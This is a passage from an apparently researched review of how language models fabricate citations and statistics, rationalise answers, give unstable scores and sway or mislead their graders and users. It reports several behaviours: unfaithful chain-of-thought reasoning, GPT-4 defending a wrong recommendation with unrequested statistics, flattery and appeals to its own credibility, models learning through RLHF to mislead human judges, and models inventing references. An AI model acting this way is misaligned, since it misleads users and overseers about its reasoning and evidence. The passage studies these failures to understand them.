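Later research has looked for the same pattern in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, pointing to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models often didn't mention them in their reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found such rationalising in several families of models, and could predict it with probes before the model wrote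 any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, also used probes, and concluded that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they start to reason in writing.

A model can give the capital of France without working it out, so settling on an answer early is not always a fault. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when models already strongly favored one answer, they mostly gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. When that initial preference was weak, the written reasoning more often misrepresented how the model got its answer. Giving a value score to an unfamiliar filter jug is more like the case where the preference is weak.

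Researchers also disagree about how common unfaithful reasoning is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that tests with hints overstate it, and that written reasoning can be reliable when researchers evaluate it with better tools. This criticism seems fair, since a model can fail to mention a hint and still describe steps it really took. Most of these experiments also use questions with fixed answers, so applying their results to ratings and recommendations takes some extrapolation.

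The evidence on open-ended advice is more indirect. Fortune (2026) reports on a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, in which various models gave advice on a workplace problem. The models tended to recommend whatever was closest to current management buzzwords rather than what best suited the situation. If a model would give much the same advice in any situation, the details it quotes from a particular one are unlikely to be the reason for its advice.

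### Confidence as a percentage

A model can also put a number on its own certainty, which would be useful if the number were lower when the model was wrong. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, tested this with questions about two data protection laws, the European Union's GDPR (99 articles) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (43 articles). The questions asked which article covers a given matter, or whether a particular article does. Some had no valid answer because no article covers the matter.

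In July 2026, Alrajeh put 60 questions on each law, in both Arabic and English, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The models could reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure, so they did not have to guess. Limits on free use stopped the collection at 372 of the 720 planned responses, only 55 of them from Gemini.

When asked directly for an article, the models were right 94–100% of the time on the GDPR but only 7–40% of the time on the Saudi law. The language of the question made little difference. The GDPR appears in far more of the text that models learn from, so they probably do worse on the Saudi law for the same reason they struggle to cite obscure papers.

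The models' stated confidence averaged 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct answers, so it was almost no help in spotting fabrications. Alrajeh counts a citation as fabricated if the article is the wrong one, no longer in force or nonexistent, so the count includes misattributed references to real articles. Someone who trusted every answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 or more would have accepted 91.1% of the fabricated citations.

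Combining Alrajeh's averages gives a rough measure of the models' overconfidence: across all their answers, they were about 91% confident and about 62% right. *Rescaling confidence* similarly finds that models' percentages cluster near the top of whatever scale they are given. A model may report 0.9 largely because that is the usual response when asked for a confidence score.

On the questions about the Saudi law that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, compared with about 15% if the wrong articles had been picked at random. The most common error was to be off by one. The models therefore seem to have encoded roughly where in the law the answer was, which may partly explain why they sounded so sure. Near misses are also hard to spot. Article 29 covers transfers of data abroad, but a reader who does not know the law would find Article 28 or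 30 just as believable.

Other errors look more like stock answers. The models wrongly cited Article 13, on the duty to inform people, 12 times across many unrelated questions, and Article 7, on consent, 10 times.

Some questions suggested a wrong article, much as the user in the cosine problem suggested a wrong product. The models accepted the suggestion in 19.2% of 52 responses and rejected it in 63.5%. Even models this unreliable about the law do not always follow a user's suggestion.

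### Asking for the same score twice

A score or ranking from a language model is not much use if it changes each time the model judges the same thing. Researchers have tested for this in AI grading and AI shopping advice.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had LLM judges rate each answer ten times. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that answer. The ratings were also poor at separating good answers from bad ones. When GPT-4 preferred one of two answers, Llama 70B scored that answer higher on a five-point scale only 50.1% of the time, and a smaller model did so 16.9% of the time. In most of the other cases, the two answers got the same score.

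*Rating Roulette* (2025) ran the same judges three times on MT-Bench, a standard test of chatbot conversations, and measured how well each judge agreed with itself. On the scale it used, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. Llama 3.1 scored 0.27, DeepSeek-R1 0.51 and Qwen 3 0.56, and even Qwen 3 gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Consistency also depended on what the judges were rating. For summaries, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were fairly consistent about coherence but not about fluency.

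Averaging many scores removes much of this noise, but a user who asks a chatbot for one score gets no averaging. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for AI in the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini as a judge and repeated each of its measures ten times on 200 examples per task. The averages were steady enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but the remaining uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking, so their order meant little.

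Some of the variation comes from how the software picks tokens, which usually involves chance. A developer can remove most of it by always taking the most likely token. That would make the score much steadier but wouldn't give it a better basis. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's consistency separately from its agreement with human ratings.

Recommendations to shoppers vary even more. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked 117 product questions written by real users, three times each, in September 2026. They used the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. For each pair of answers to the same question, they divided the number of products in both answers by the number in either. Two lists of five products with three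 in common overlap by 3/7, or 43%.

| System | Average overlap between repeats | Answers that call a product "best" | Answers with a first-person preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18% | 73% | 79% |
| Gemini | 29% | 43% | 7% |
| Google AI Overviews | 42% | 48% | 2% |

Of the three systems, ChatGPT gave the least repeatable recommendations and worded them most emphatically, with phrases such as "my pick". Its lists differed from one another about as much as they differed from those in AI Overviews. For 27–40% of questions, depending on the system, some repeats called a product "best" and others did not.

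The real overlap is somewhat higher than these figures, because the comparison treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. The sources also changed between repeats, and ChatGPT's overlapped by only 26% on average. A different recommendation may therefore come from different search results rather than invention. This variation still undermines a claim like "the best of the 38 filter jugs on sale", which should not depend on which web pages the search returned.

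Other studies found the same instability, but their figures depend heavily on how they measured it. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports on a test by the research company SparkToro, in which volunteers ran 2,961 prompts. The chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI search would return the same list of brands twice was below 1 in 100. MediaPost puts the chance of getting the same list in the same order at about 1 in 1,000. Requiring the same list is a very strict test, because two lists of ten brands that differ by a single brand fail it even though they overlap by 82%.

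In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) found overlaps of 50–61% when they repeated the same prompts on ChatGPT and Claude. They compared brands rather than individual products, which probably explains some of the difference from the 18% for ChatGPT. All four researchers work for Unusual, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject.

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) concludes that AI assistants have stable preferences. Each assistant's favourite brand appeared among the first five recommendations in 70–76% of its 207 responses. This is compatible with the finding that lists keep changing, because an assistant can name the same well-known brand most of the time while the rest of the list, and the order, vary. For a shopper, a brand that turns up in several repeated answers is at least a stable recommendation,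 but its position in any one list means very little.

### Statistics with no measurement behind them

There is much less evidence on invented statistics than on invented references, because there is no index of measurements to check statistics against. The best evidence comes from summaries, where any figure missing from the source text is suspect. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how often chatbots invent statistics in everyday answers.

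Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, studied how training affects invented figures in financial summaries. They further trained versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions, on different sets of examples. Each version then summarised 240 texts, 80 of them excerpts from real company reports, and Li and Liu searched the summaries for amounts of money that did not appear in the source text.

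| Further training | Summaries with an invented amount of money |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4% |
| 1,000 examples of financial writing | 82.5% |
| 3,500 examples of financial writing | 64.6% |
| 3,500 examples, including financial questions and calculations | 90.8% |

The model invented more numbers after the training with calculations, which should have made it better with them. The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 98%, which does not match its results. Li and Liu included the 3,500 examples of financial writing to check whether the amount of training caused the increase, and it did not. The lower rate for the version trained on those examples is partly misleading, because that version sometimes repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it less room to invent anything.

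The starkest results came from texts that contained no absolute quantities. The original model invented an amount for 0.8% of these, and the two main retrained versions did so for 90–100%. The retrained models had learned to put figures in financial summaries even when the text had none. Training on example answers had a similar effect on invented references in Naboulsi's study.

Many of the invented amounts recurred in summaries of unrelated texts, including "USD 3.3 billion" and an operating cash flow of "USD 1011 million". The most frequent of these stock figures appeared in 37% to 50% of the retrained models' summaries. In the cosine problem, the model adjusted its number to fit an answer, whereas these precise-looking amounts were set before the model read the text and had nothing to do with the company in question.

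These rates should not be applied to ChatGPT or Claude. The base model is small and dates from 2023, and Li and Liu's training examples did not teach it when to leave numbers out. The study is better evidence of how a habit of inventing figures can arise than of how common it is today.

### What happens when the user asks for proof

Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when Boston Consulting Group staff asked GPT-4 to justify recommendations they doubted. The consultants had to decide which of its clothing brands a fictitious company should invest in. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

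When the consultants first questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 responded with many statistics and other information that supported it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the users had not asked for much of this material. If they kept questioning the recommendation, the model apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but did not change its conclusion. It then used a wider range of arguments, including appeals to its own credibility. An abstract of Stackpole's (2026) article gives the number of consultants as 244. Walsh describes the 72 consultants as those who tried to validate the output, so the larger figure may include everyone who used GPT-4.

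The statistics in these replies certainly came after the verdict, but the study doesn't establish whether they were invented, because it classified the model's rhetoric. The model could have picked a few accurate figures because they favoured its choice.

In BCG's own account of what appears to be the same task, the consultants had interviews with company executives and a spreadsheet of financial results for three brands. BCG designed the case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. 85% of consultants working without AI found the right brand, and those who used GPT-4 did 23% worse. Many of them later described the model's rationale as very convincing. BCG says GPT-4 came up with this rationale after making its recommendation, but presents this as a general fact about language models, not as something the experiment measured.

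Downes (2026) objects, among other things, that the case used by Randazzo and colleagues may not have a correct answer, which would make it quite reasonable to defend a recommendation against an expert. The 85% figure is evidence against this, since most people who worked from the same material without AI reached the same conclusion. It does not settle the question, because BCG wrote the case, and people with the same training may read a set of accounts in the same way.

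Downes also argues that a model asked to validate its answer is simply imitating how people respond to that request. This argument is harder to dismiss, because a good analyst asked for justification would also supply more data. A better test would challenge the model on both correct and incorrect recommendations. If it defended both with equally impressive figures, users could not rely on the figures to decide which recommendation to trust. No such comparison appears in the published summaries.

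His remaining objection, that GPT-4 dates from 2023, is a serious one. Newer models have been trained differently and may back down more easily or check their figures with tools. The available evidence comes from other settings. Claude Fable 5's admission that it had fabricated claims comes from a single conversation, and the Esade study covered several models but didn't test how they responded to a challenge. To find out whether current models behave like GPT-4, researchers would need to repeat the clothing-brand exercise with them and check each new figure against the spreadsheet.

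## How human and AI graders respond to answers that look supported

People and programs that grade answers for training must decide how much a reply full of statistics is worth, as the consultants who questioned GPT-4's recommendation did. Their choices shape what a model writes later. Naboulsi's simple preference model, which used only surface features, favoured answers with more references. Several research groups have examined whether real graders do the same.

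### From a grader's choice to a reward

Preference training usually starts with pairs of answers to the same question. A grader picks the better answer in each pair, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the picks. The reward model gives each answer a score *s*. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is

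P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the grader's choices between pairs of answers.

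This procedure does not record why the grader picked an answer. Two copies of the answer about the Alder 200 filter jug could have identical wording and differ only in whether Hartmann and Oyelaran's article exists. A grader who does not look up the article will choose each copy about half the time, so the reward model will learn to score them equally, and training will not make the model favor the real article over an invented one.

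If a grader likes references in general, they raise the score whether they are real or not. Suppose a model can recall a suitable article for three questions out of ten. On the other seven, it can get the extra points only by inventing a reference. Even occasional checking could change this. If an invented reference gains one point when nobody checks it and loses nine when somebody does, inventing references raises the average score only while graders check fewer than one in ten.

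### What users of search chatbots prefer

Search Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and vote for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected 12,652 votes there between March and May 2025 and found, in *Search Arena* (2025), that users tended to prefer answers with more citations.

To test whether the content of cited pages affected votes, the researchers took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request and downloaded the cited pages. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. When they added these counts to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes, the coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. The coefficient for contradicting citations was not significant, but that may be only because they were rare in a sample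 of 800 conversations.

These coefficients take the place of the score difference in the formula above. However, Miroyan and colleagues normalised the differences between answers, so a coefficient gives the effect of one step on that normalised scale, which is not the same as one extra citation. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, the chance of winning with a one-step lead is

- supporting citations: 1/(1 + e^−0.29) ≈ 57.2%
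- irrelevant citations: 1/(1 + e^−0.27) ≈ 56.7%

Irrelevant citations increased preference for an answer almost as much as supporting ones did, though both effects were small. Length had a slightly larger effect, with a coefficient of 0.334, or about a 58% chance of being preferred.

The analysis is correlational, and the number of citations may partly reflect other qualities of an answer. A chatbot that searches more widely will tend to cite more pages and may also write a better answer. One of the search company Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its comparisons with a large amount of retrieved text and 57.6% with a medium amount. Users who favoured longer lists of sources may therefore sometimes have chosen the better answer.

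The number of citations had the largest effect when people asked for analysis and no significant effect when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. A plausible explanation is that people can try out a fix for a program but can't test a market analysis that way, so they may judge the analysis by how well researched it looks.

The irrelevant citations in this study were mostly misattributed references. Some pages were only loosely related to the claim, and in other cases the model made up the connection or strayed slightly from what the page said. The researchers excluded conversations with pages they could not retrieve, which would have removed most invented web addresses. The study therefore did not directly measure how users respond to fabricated references, though users who never click a link would presumably treat them the same as irrelevant ones.

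### What researchers prefer

Scientists who vote on answers about scientific literature seem to be harder to impress. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a similar platform for such questions, collected 20,832 votes. The first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. Both models in a comparison received the same 30 passages from the literature and wrote in plain text, so neither could win by finding better papers or using better formatting.

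The number of citations hardly mattered here, with a coefficient of 0.039, compared with 0.209 in Search Arena. But answers with supporting citations did better (coefficient 0.155, a win rate of about 54%) than answers with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154, about 46%).

Differences in labeling may explain part of the contrast with Search Arena. Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together, while Miroyan and colleagues separated them. If researchers objected strongly to contradicting citations but did not care about irrelevant ones, the combined coefficient would still be negative.

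Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and added 169 from ResearchQA, a smaller collection in which 31 annotators with PhD-level training compared answers to scientific questions. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured by entropy:

diversity = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, even though the number of citations is the same.

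The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer grows by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation).

| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |

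Hou and colleagues found that citation count had a negative effect, whereas Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient on the same platform. The two results are compatible if researchers like additional sources but dislike repetition. Hou and colleagues held the diversity of sources constant, along with length and content, so the extra citations mostly repeat papers that the answer has already cited, which readers may well find tiresome.

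A mismatch is a citation in the text that has no entry in the reference list, or an entry in the list that the text never cites. Readers can notice either one without opening any sources, so the penalty for mismatches is weaker evidence of careful checking than it first appears. The size of the penalty is also uncertain because there were only 169 comparisons.

### Why the results differ

| Votes | Who judged | What they asked about | Access to the sources |
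|---|---|---|---|
| Search Arena | Members of the public | Their own requests, from product comparisons to news | Links in the answer |
| SciArena | Researchers | Scientific literature | Cited papers available |
| ResearchQA | Annotators with PhD-level training | Questions drawn from survey articles | Cited papers available |

Expertise probably accounts for much of the difference. A chemist who asks a chemistry question may already know some of the cited papers, and can notice that one is about something else without opening it. Someone comparing two laptops is less likely to recognise the pages an answer cites.

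Access to sources probably matters less than it might seem, because Search Arena users also had links. Judges may not have read the sources available to them, and none of the three sets of votes shows how often they opened one before voting. The researchers who voted in SciArena may have checked more often, because they had training and an explicit task.

The questions also differed. Fewer than a fifth of the requests in Search Arena were simple factual lookups, and many asked for recommendations or creative writing, where citations matter less. In SciArena, much of the task was to cite the literature correctly. No study has varied one of these three factors while keeping the others fixed, so their relative importance is unknown. Votes also show only which of two answers someone prefers, while the trust experiments with ordinary users measure whether people believe an answer.

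The choice of graders therefore matters for training. Votes like those in Search Arena would reward a model for adding citations with little regard to what they support, while votes like those in SciArena would provide only a modest incentive to get them right.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes per item to judge whether a model had answered questions about a text correctly or written correct programs. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs, according to a summary of the work.

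These often-cited figures now look doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, but the original study is a poor guide to how large the effect is in practice.

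### When the grader is a language model

Developers also use LLM judges to label preferences, because experts are slow and expensive. These judges can show *authority bias*, which *BiasScope* (2026) describes as giving too much weight to authoritative sources, or to phrases such as "studies show", and too little to accuracy and logic. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical telecommunications example in which a judge scores an answer that cites nonexistent technical standards above a correct answer with no citations. An engineer who followed the higher-scored answer could then misconfigure a network.

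Tests for authority bias usually add invented sources to an answer and check whether the judge changes its verdict. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a language model rewrote incorrect answers with one or two fake citations and academic jargon while keeping the original claim. It also rewrote the correct answers in a casual or hesitant style. Both changes could push the judge toward the wrong answer, so if the judge picks it, the fake citations may not be the reason. The judge may have marked down the correct answer for sounding unsure.

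Hou and colleagues gave four open-weight models the same pairs of answers that people had judged. The models had no access to the cited papers. On the SciArena pairs, all four favoured diverse citations by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 for people. Their preferences on the number of citations differed. When an answer had a one-step lead in citation count, Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge answers, favoured it 12.8 points less and Llama 2.1 points less, while Gemma and Qwen showed no significant preference. On ResearchQA, none of the four showed people's strong dislike of mismatched citations.

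The researchers then put errors in the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing the answer's text. When they changed the publication years or shuffled the words in the titles, the judges chose that answer less often, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong years in the past lowered the judges' preference more than years in the future, even though a future publication year is obviously wrong.

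Swapping the web addresses among the references lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the judges. Yet every swapped address sends the reader to the wrong paper, like the working identifiers that Ansari found attached to invented NeurIPS citations. The judges evidently respond to how a reference list looks rather than checking it.

LLM judges are also a poor substitute for expert opinion on such answers. Zhao and colleagues asked a range of models to predict 2,000 of the researchers' votes. The best, OpenAI's o3, got 65.1% right, and the worst got 57.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. When a second researcher in a similar field judged the same pairs, they agreed with the first about 82% of the time. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

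A judge can assess citations better if it can read the source. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), the judge receives the retrieved text and decides whether it supports a specific claim. This question is narrower than which answer is better, and the judge has the text it needs to answer it. The judge can still make mistakes, but it no longer accepts an invented reference merely because it looks right.

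### One impossible statistic among four sources

Language models also read evidence for users, for example when summarising conflicting reports. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models notice statistics that cannot be true, running over a million trials with six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the open-weight models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

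Each trial was a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of the same quantity, and someone asked the model for its best estimate. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know what share of a company's customers stay. A senior partner, a bank and one of the company's customers put the figure at 45–48%, while the firm's own analyst says 75%.

The researchers varied only how the analyst presented this estimate. In some trials the analyst only stated it. In others the analyst described a sensible method, based on 2,400 customer accounts, with or without statistics. The valid statistics included a 95% confidence interval of 72–78%, and the impossible ones included an interval of 74.97–75.03%. With 2,400 accounts, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the impossible one would require about eight million accounts. In another set of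 trials, the analyst used technical jargon that did not suit the task.

To measure how far the model followed the analyst, Pradhan and Goley used a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (*ŷ* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*),

where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's and *c* is the average of the other three. An index of 0 means that the model stayed with the others, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's figure. In one trial about the spread of a disease, the other sources put the share of people infected at 2.5%, 3.0% and 2.8%, an average of 2.77%, and the analyst said 10.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 8.5%, so the index was

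(8.5 − 2.77)/(10.5 − 2.77) ≈ 0.74.

When the analyst stood alone against the other three, a sensible method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 compared with a bare claim. Much of that increase came from the description of the method. Adding valid statistics raised the index further, and adding impossible statistics instead produced about 74% of that further rise. (The match with the 0.74 above is a coincidence.) For example, if the method alone gave an index of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.50, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.47.

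Technical jargon that didn't suit the task had almost no more influence on the models than a bare claim, so they did respond to whether a method fitted the task. Disclosing a conflict of interest also made very little difference, changing the index by about 0.02.

### Spotting the flaw and using the figure anyway

When Pradhan and Goley showed the same six models the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review, each model named the impossible interval in at least 95% of cases. In the group chat, the models rarely mentioned it, and when they did, they often used the analyst's figure anyway. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure as "the most methodologically rigorous" and gave 75% as its own estimate.

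The results varied a lot between scenarios, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show. In the last three rows, 25% would mean the analyst had the same influence as each of the other sources.

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Customer retention | Advertising returns | Disease prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the exact flaw when reviewing the message alone | 100% | 15% | 96% |
| Questioned the statistic in the group chat | 15.4% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
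| Endorsed the analyst after questioning the statistic | 65% | 84% | 89% |
| Analyst's share of influence, method only | 60% | 66% | 74% |
| Share with valid statistics | 72% | 77% | 75% |
| Share with impossible statistics | 60% | 80% | 84% |

The retention scenario reflects less badly on the models than the overall result suggests. In that scenario, impossible statistics gave the analyst no more influence than the method alone. Pradhan and Goley say that a rational reader should treat impossible statistics as no more credible than no statistics. Opus roughly did this, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 behaved similarly.

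The advertising scenario tests something else, because most models could not find the flaw even when looking for it. The experiment split 14 regions into two groups of seven. There are 3,432 ways to do that, so the smallest possible *p*-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the advertising had no effect) is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reported 0.00003, which is below that minimum, but a model has to do this calculation to detect the error.

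The disease scenario is the best evidence for the main claim. The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two kinds of data that are too noisy to give more than about 0.75. Opus nearly always noticed this in a review but almost never in the chat, where the analyst influenced it more with the impossible 0.97 than with the valid 0.71. Opus apparently took the number at face value, since a higher correlation would be better evidence if it were real.

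Some of the gap between the reviewing and estimating results may come from the instructions rather than the presence of other sources. Under the review prompt, the models had to look for statistical problems, and all six criticised every valid claim too, whereas under the chat prompt they only had to give an estimate.

### Telling the model to check

Pradhan and Goley tested whether prompting helps by adding instructions to the chat. Asking the models to evaluate all sources critically did not help. Asking them to verify the statistics reduced the influence of impossible figures on some models, but usually reduced the influence of valid ones too. A third prompt listed the exact checks to make, such as whether the width of an interval fits the sample size. Nobody could write such a list without knowing the flaw in advance, so the results with this prompt show the most that prompting might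 achieve.

| Model | Index with impossible statistics, before and after the checklist | Index with valid statistics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

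The checklist widened the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus, so Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that prompting produces blanket scepticism seems too harsh. Their conclusion does fit the results for Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, where the checklist made the impossible figures much less influential but also reduced the influence of the valid ones somewhat. That reduction could matter a great deal to a user whose sources are mostly reliable.

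When Qwen and OLMo read a message alone, a probe of their internal activity could tell impossible statistics from valid ones. Trained in one scenario and tested in another, it scored about 0.87 on average, where 0.5 is guessing. In the group chat, the score fell to 0.52 for Qwen and 0.56 for OLMo. The models' activity still reflected whether the method suited the task, so they had not stopped processing the message entirely.

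Preference training does not seem to have caused the blind spot. OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from each stage of its training, and the model barely distinguished valid from impossible statistics even after training on example answers alone, before preference training. The index differed between the two by 0.02 at that stage, 0.02 after preference training and 0.06 at the end. In Naboulsi's results on invented references, most of the rise also came before preference training.

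An invented statistic is also unusually easy to catch when it is impossible, because readers can prove it false from the message alone. If the analyst had made up the interval of 72–78%, even careful reading would not have revealed it.

### Fake citations on true and false claims

A model can also misjudge a claim because of the citation attached to it. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built a set of 220,564 prompts to measure this. They took true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and tested each one both without a citation and with a real or fabricated one. An LLM judge with access to the correct answers graded the responses of seven models, and it generally agreed with human annotators on a sample of 1,500.

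The table shows what happened when the researchers attached fabricated citations.

| Model | Change in error rate on true claims (points) | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 | Fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | +19.6 | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 | No clear change |

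All seven models did worse on true claims. On false claims, the error rates of Llama, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini fell by 6.5 to 13.9 points, but these three models also had the largest losses on true claims. They seem to have become more inclined to reject any claim that came with a citation, whether it was true or false.

Khurana and colleagues attribute the errors to the pressure of authority. Deference cannot easily explain the results for true claims, because a model that deferred to a citation would accept a true claim more readily. It better explains the results for Gemma and Phi-4 on false claims, where a fake citation made them up to 4.6 points more likely to be wrong.

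Models may have made some of the errors because they suspected that the citation didn't match the claim. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, and a model may reasonably doubt a statement about geography that cites a medical journal. On true claims with fabricated citations, the models made the most errors in general knowledge, where even the "real" citations were details of unrelated papers from other fields. Citations from the wrong field did more harm in most comparisons, although they made no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5.

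Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points, so citations had an effect whether or not their sources existed. The prestige of the cited journal had no consistent effect on any model.

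## How often references are invented

Khurana and colleagues wrote the fake citations for their experiment themselves. Estimates of how often models invent references on their own range from 98% of one small model's responses to about one reference in 24,000. The high figures come from asking models for references, and the low ones from checking the reference lists of published papers, where an author has usually chosen, or at least seen, each entry. Figures vary widely even among audits of the same kind, partly because auditors count differently.

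### The steps of an audit

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a program to check references and used it on both models' answers and published papers. The program first extracts each reference and splits it into title, authors, year and venue. This is difficult because text from a PDF often contains broken words and misread characters. The program then searches for the title in DBLP (an index of computer science papers), then in Google Scholar and finally on the open web. If it finds nothing, a language model rereads the original text in case the extraction garbled the title, and the program searches again.

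The program then scores the similarity of the reference's title and the closest match's title from 0 to 1, and treats them as the same work if the score is above 0.9. This threshold allows a difference of about one or two words in a long title. In published papers, 0.4% of references scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of the references that models had written.

A failed match doesn't prove that a reference is invented. The program flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references that Xu and colleagues took from published papers, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month looking for them by hand.

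| What the hand search found | References | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A real work that the program had missed | 1,301 | 51% |
| A website, code repository or other non-academic source | 490 | 19% |
| A real work cited with wrong details | 136 | 5% |
| Nothing | 603 | 24% |

Counting every flag as an invention would have overstated the problem about fourfold. Some of the faulty references also had causes other than AI. One untraceable reference appeared in a security paper in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a real paper on image recognition, probably because a "cite" button on the website OpenReview supplied that title.

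Finally, auditors need to estimate both how often they wrongly flag sound references and how often they miss faulty ones. Xu and colleagues hand-checked 400 references that the program had accepted and found no faulty ones. As a rule of thumb, finding none in a sample of *n* means that the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*, which here is 0.75%. Since 0.75% of 2.2 million is over 16,000, the program could have missed far more faulty references than the 739 it helped to find. Xu and colleagues accordingly treat their count as a lower bound.

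### Asking models for references

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) reports that 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited in short literature reviews did not exist, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Three audits from 2026 cover many more models.

| Audit | Task | Models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | List 10, 20 or 30 references in one of 40 areas of computer science | 13 | 14.2% (DeepSeek V3.1) | 94.9% (Hunyuan-A13B) |
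| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Recommend recent or classic works in one of four subjects | 10 | 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) | 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
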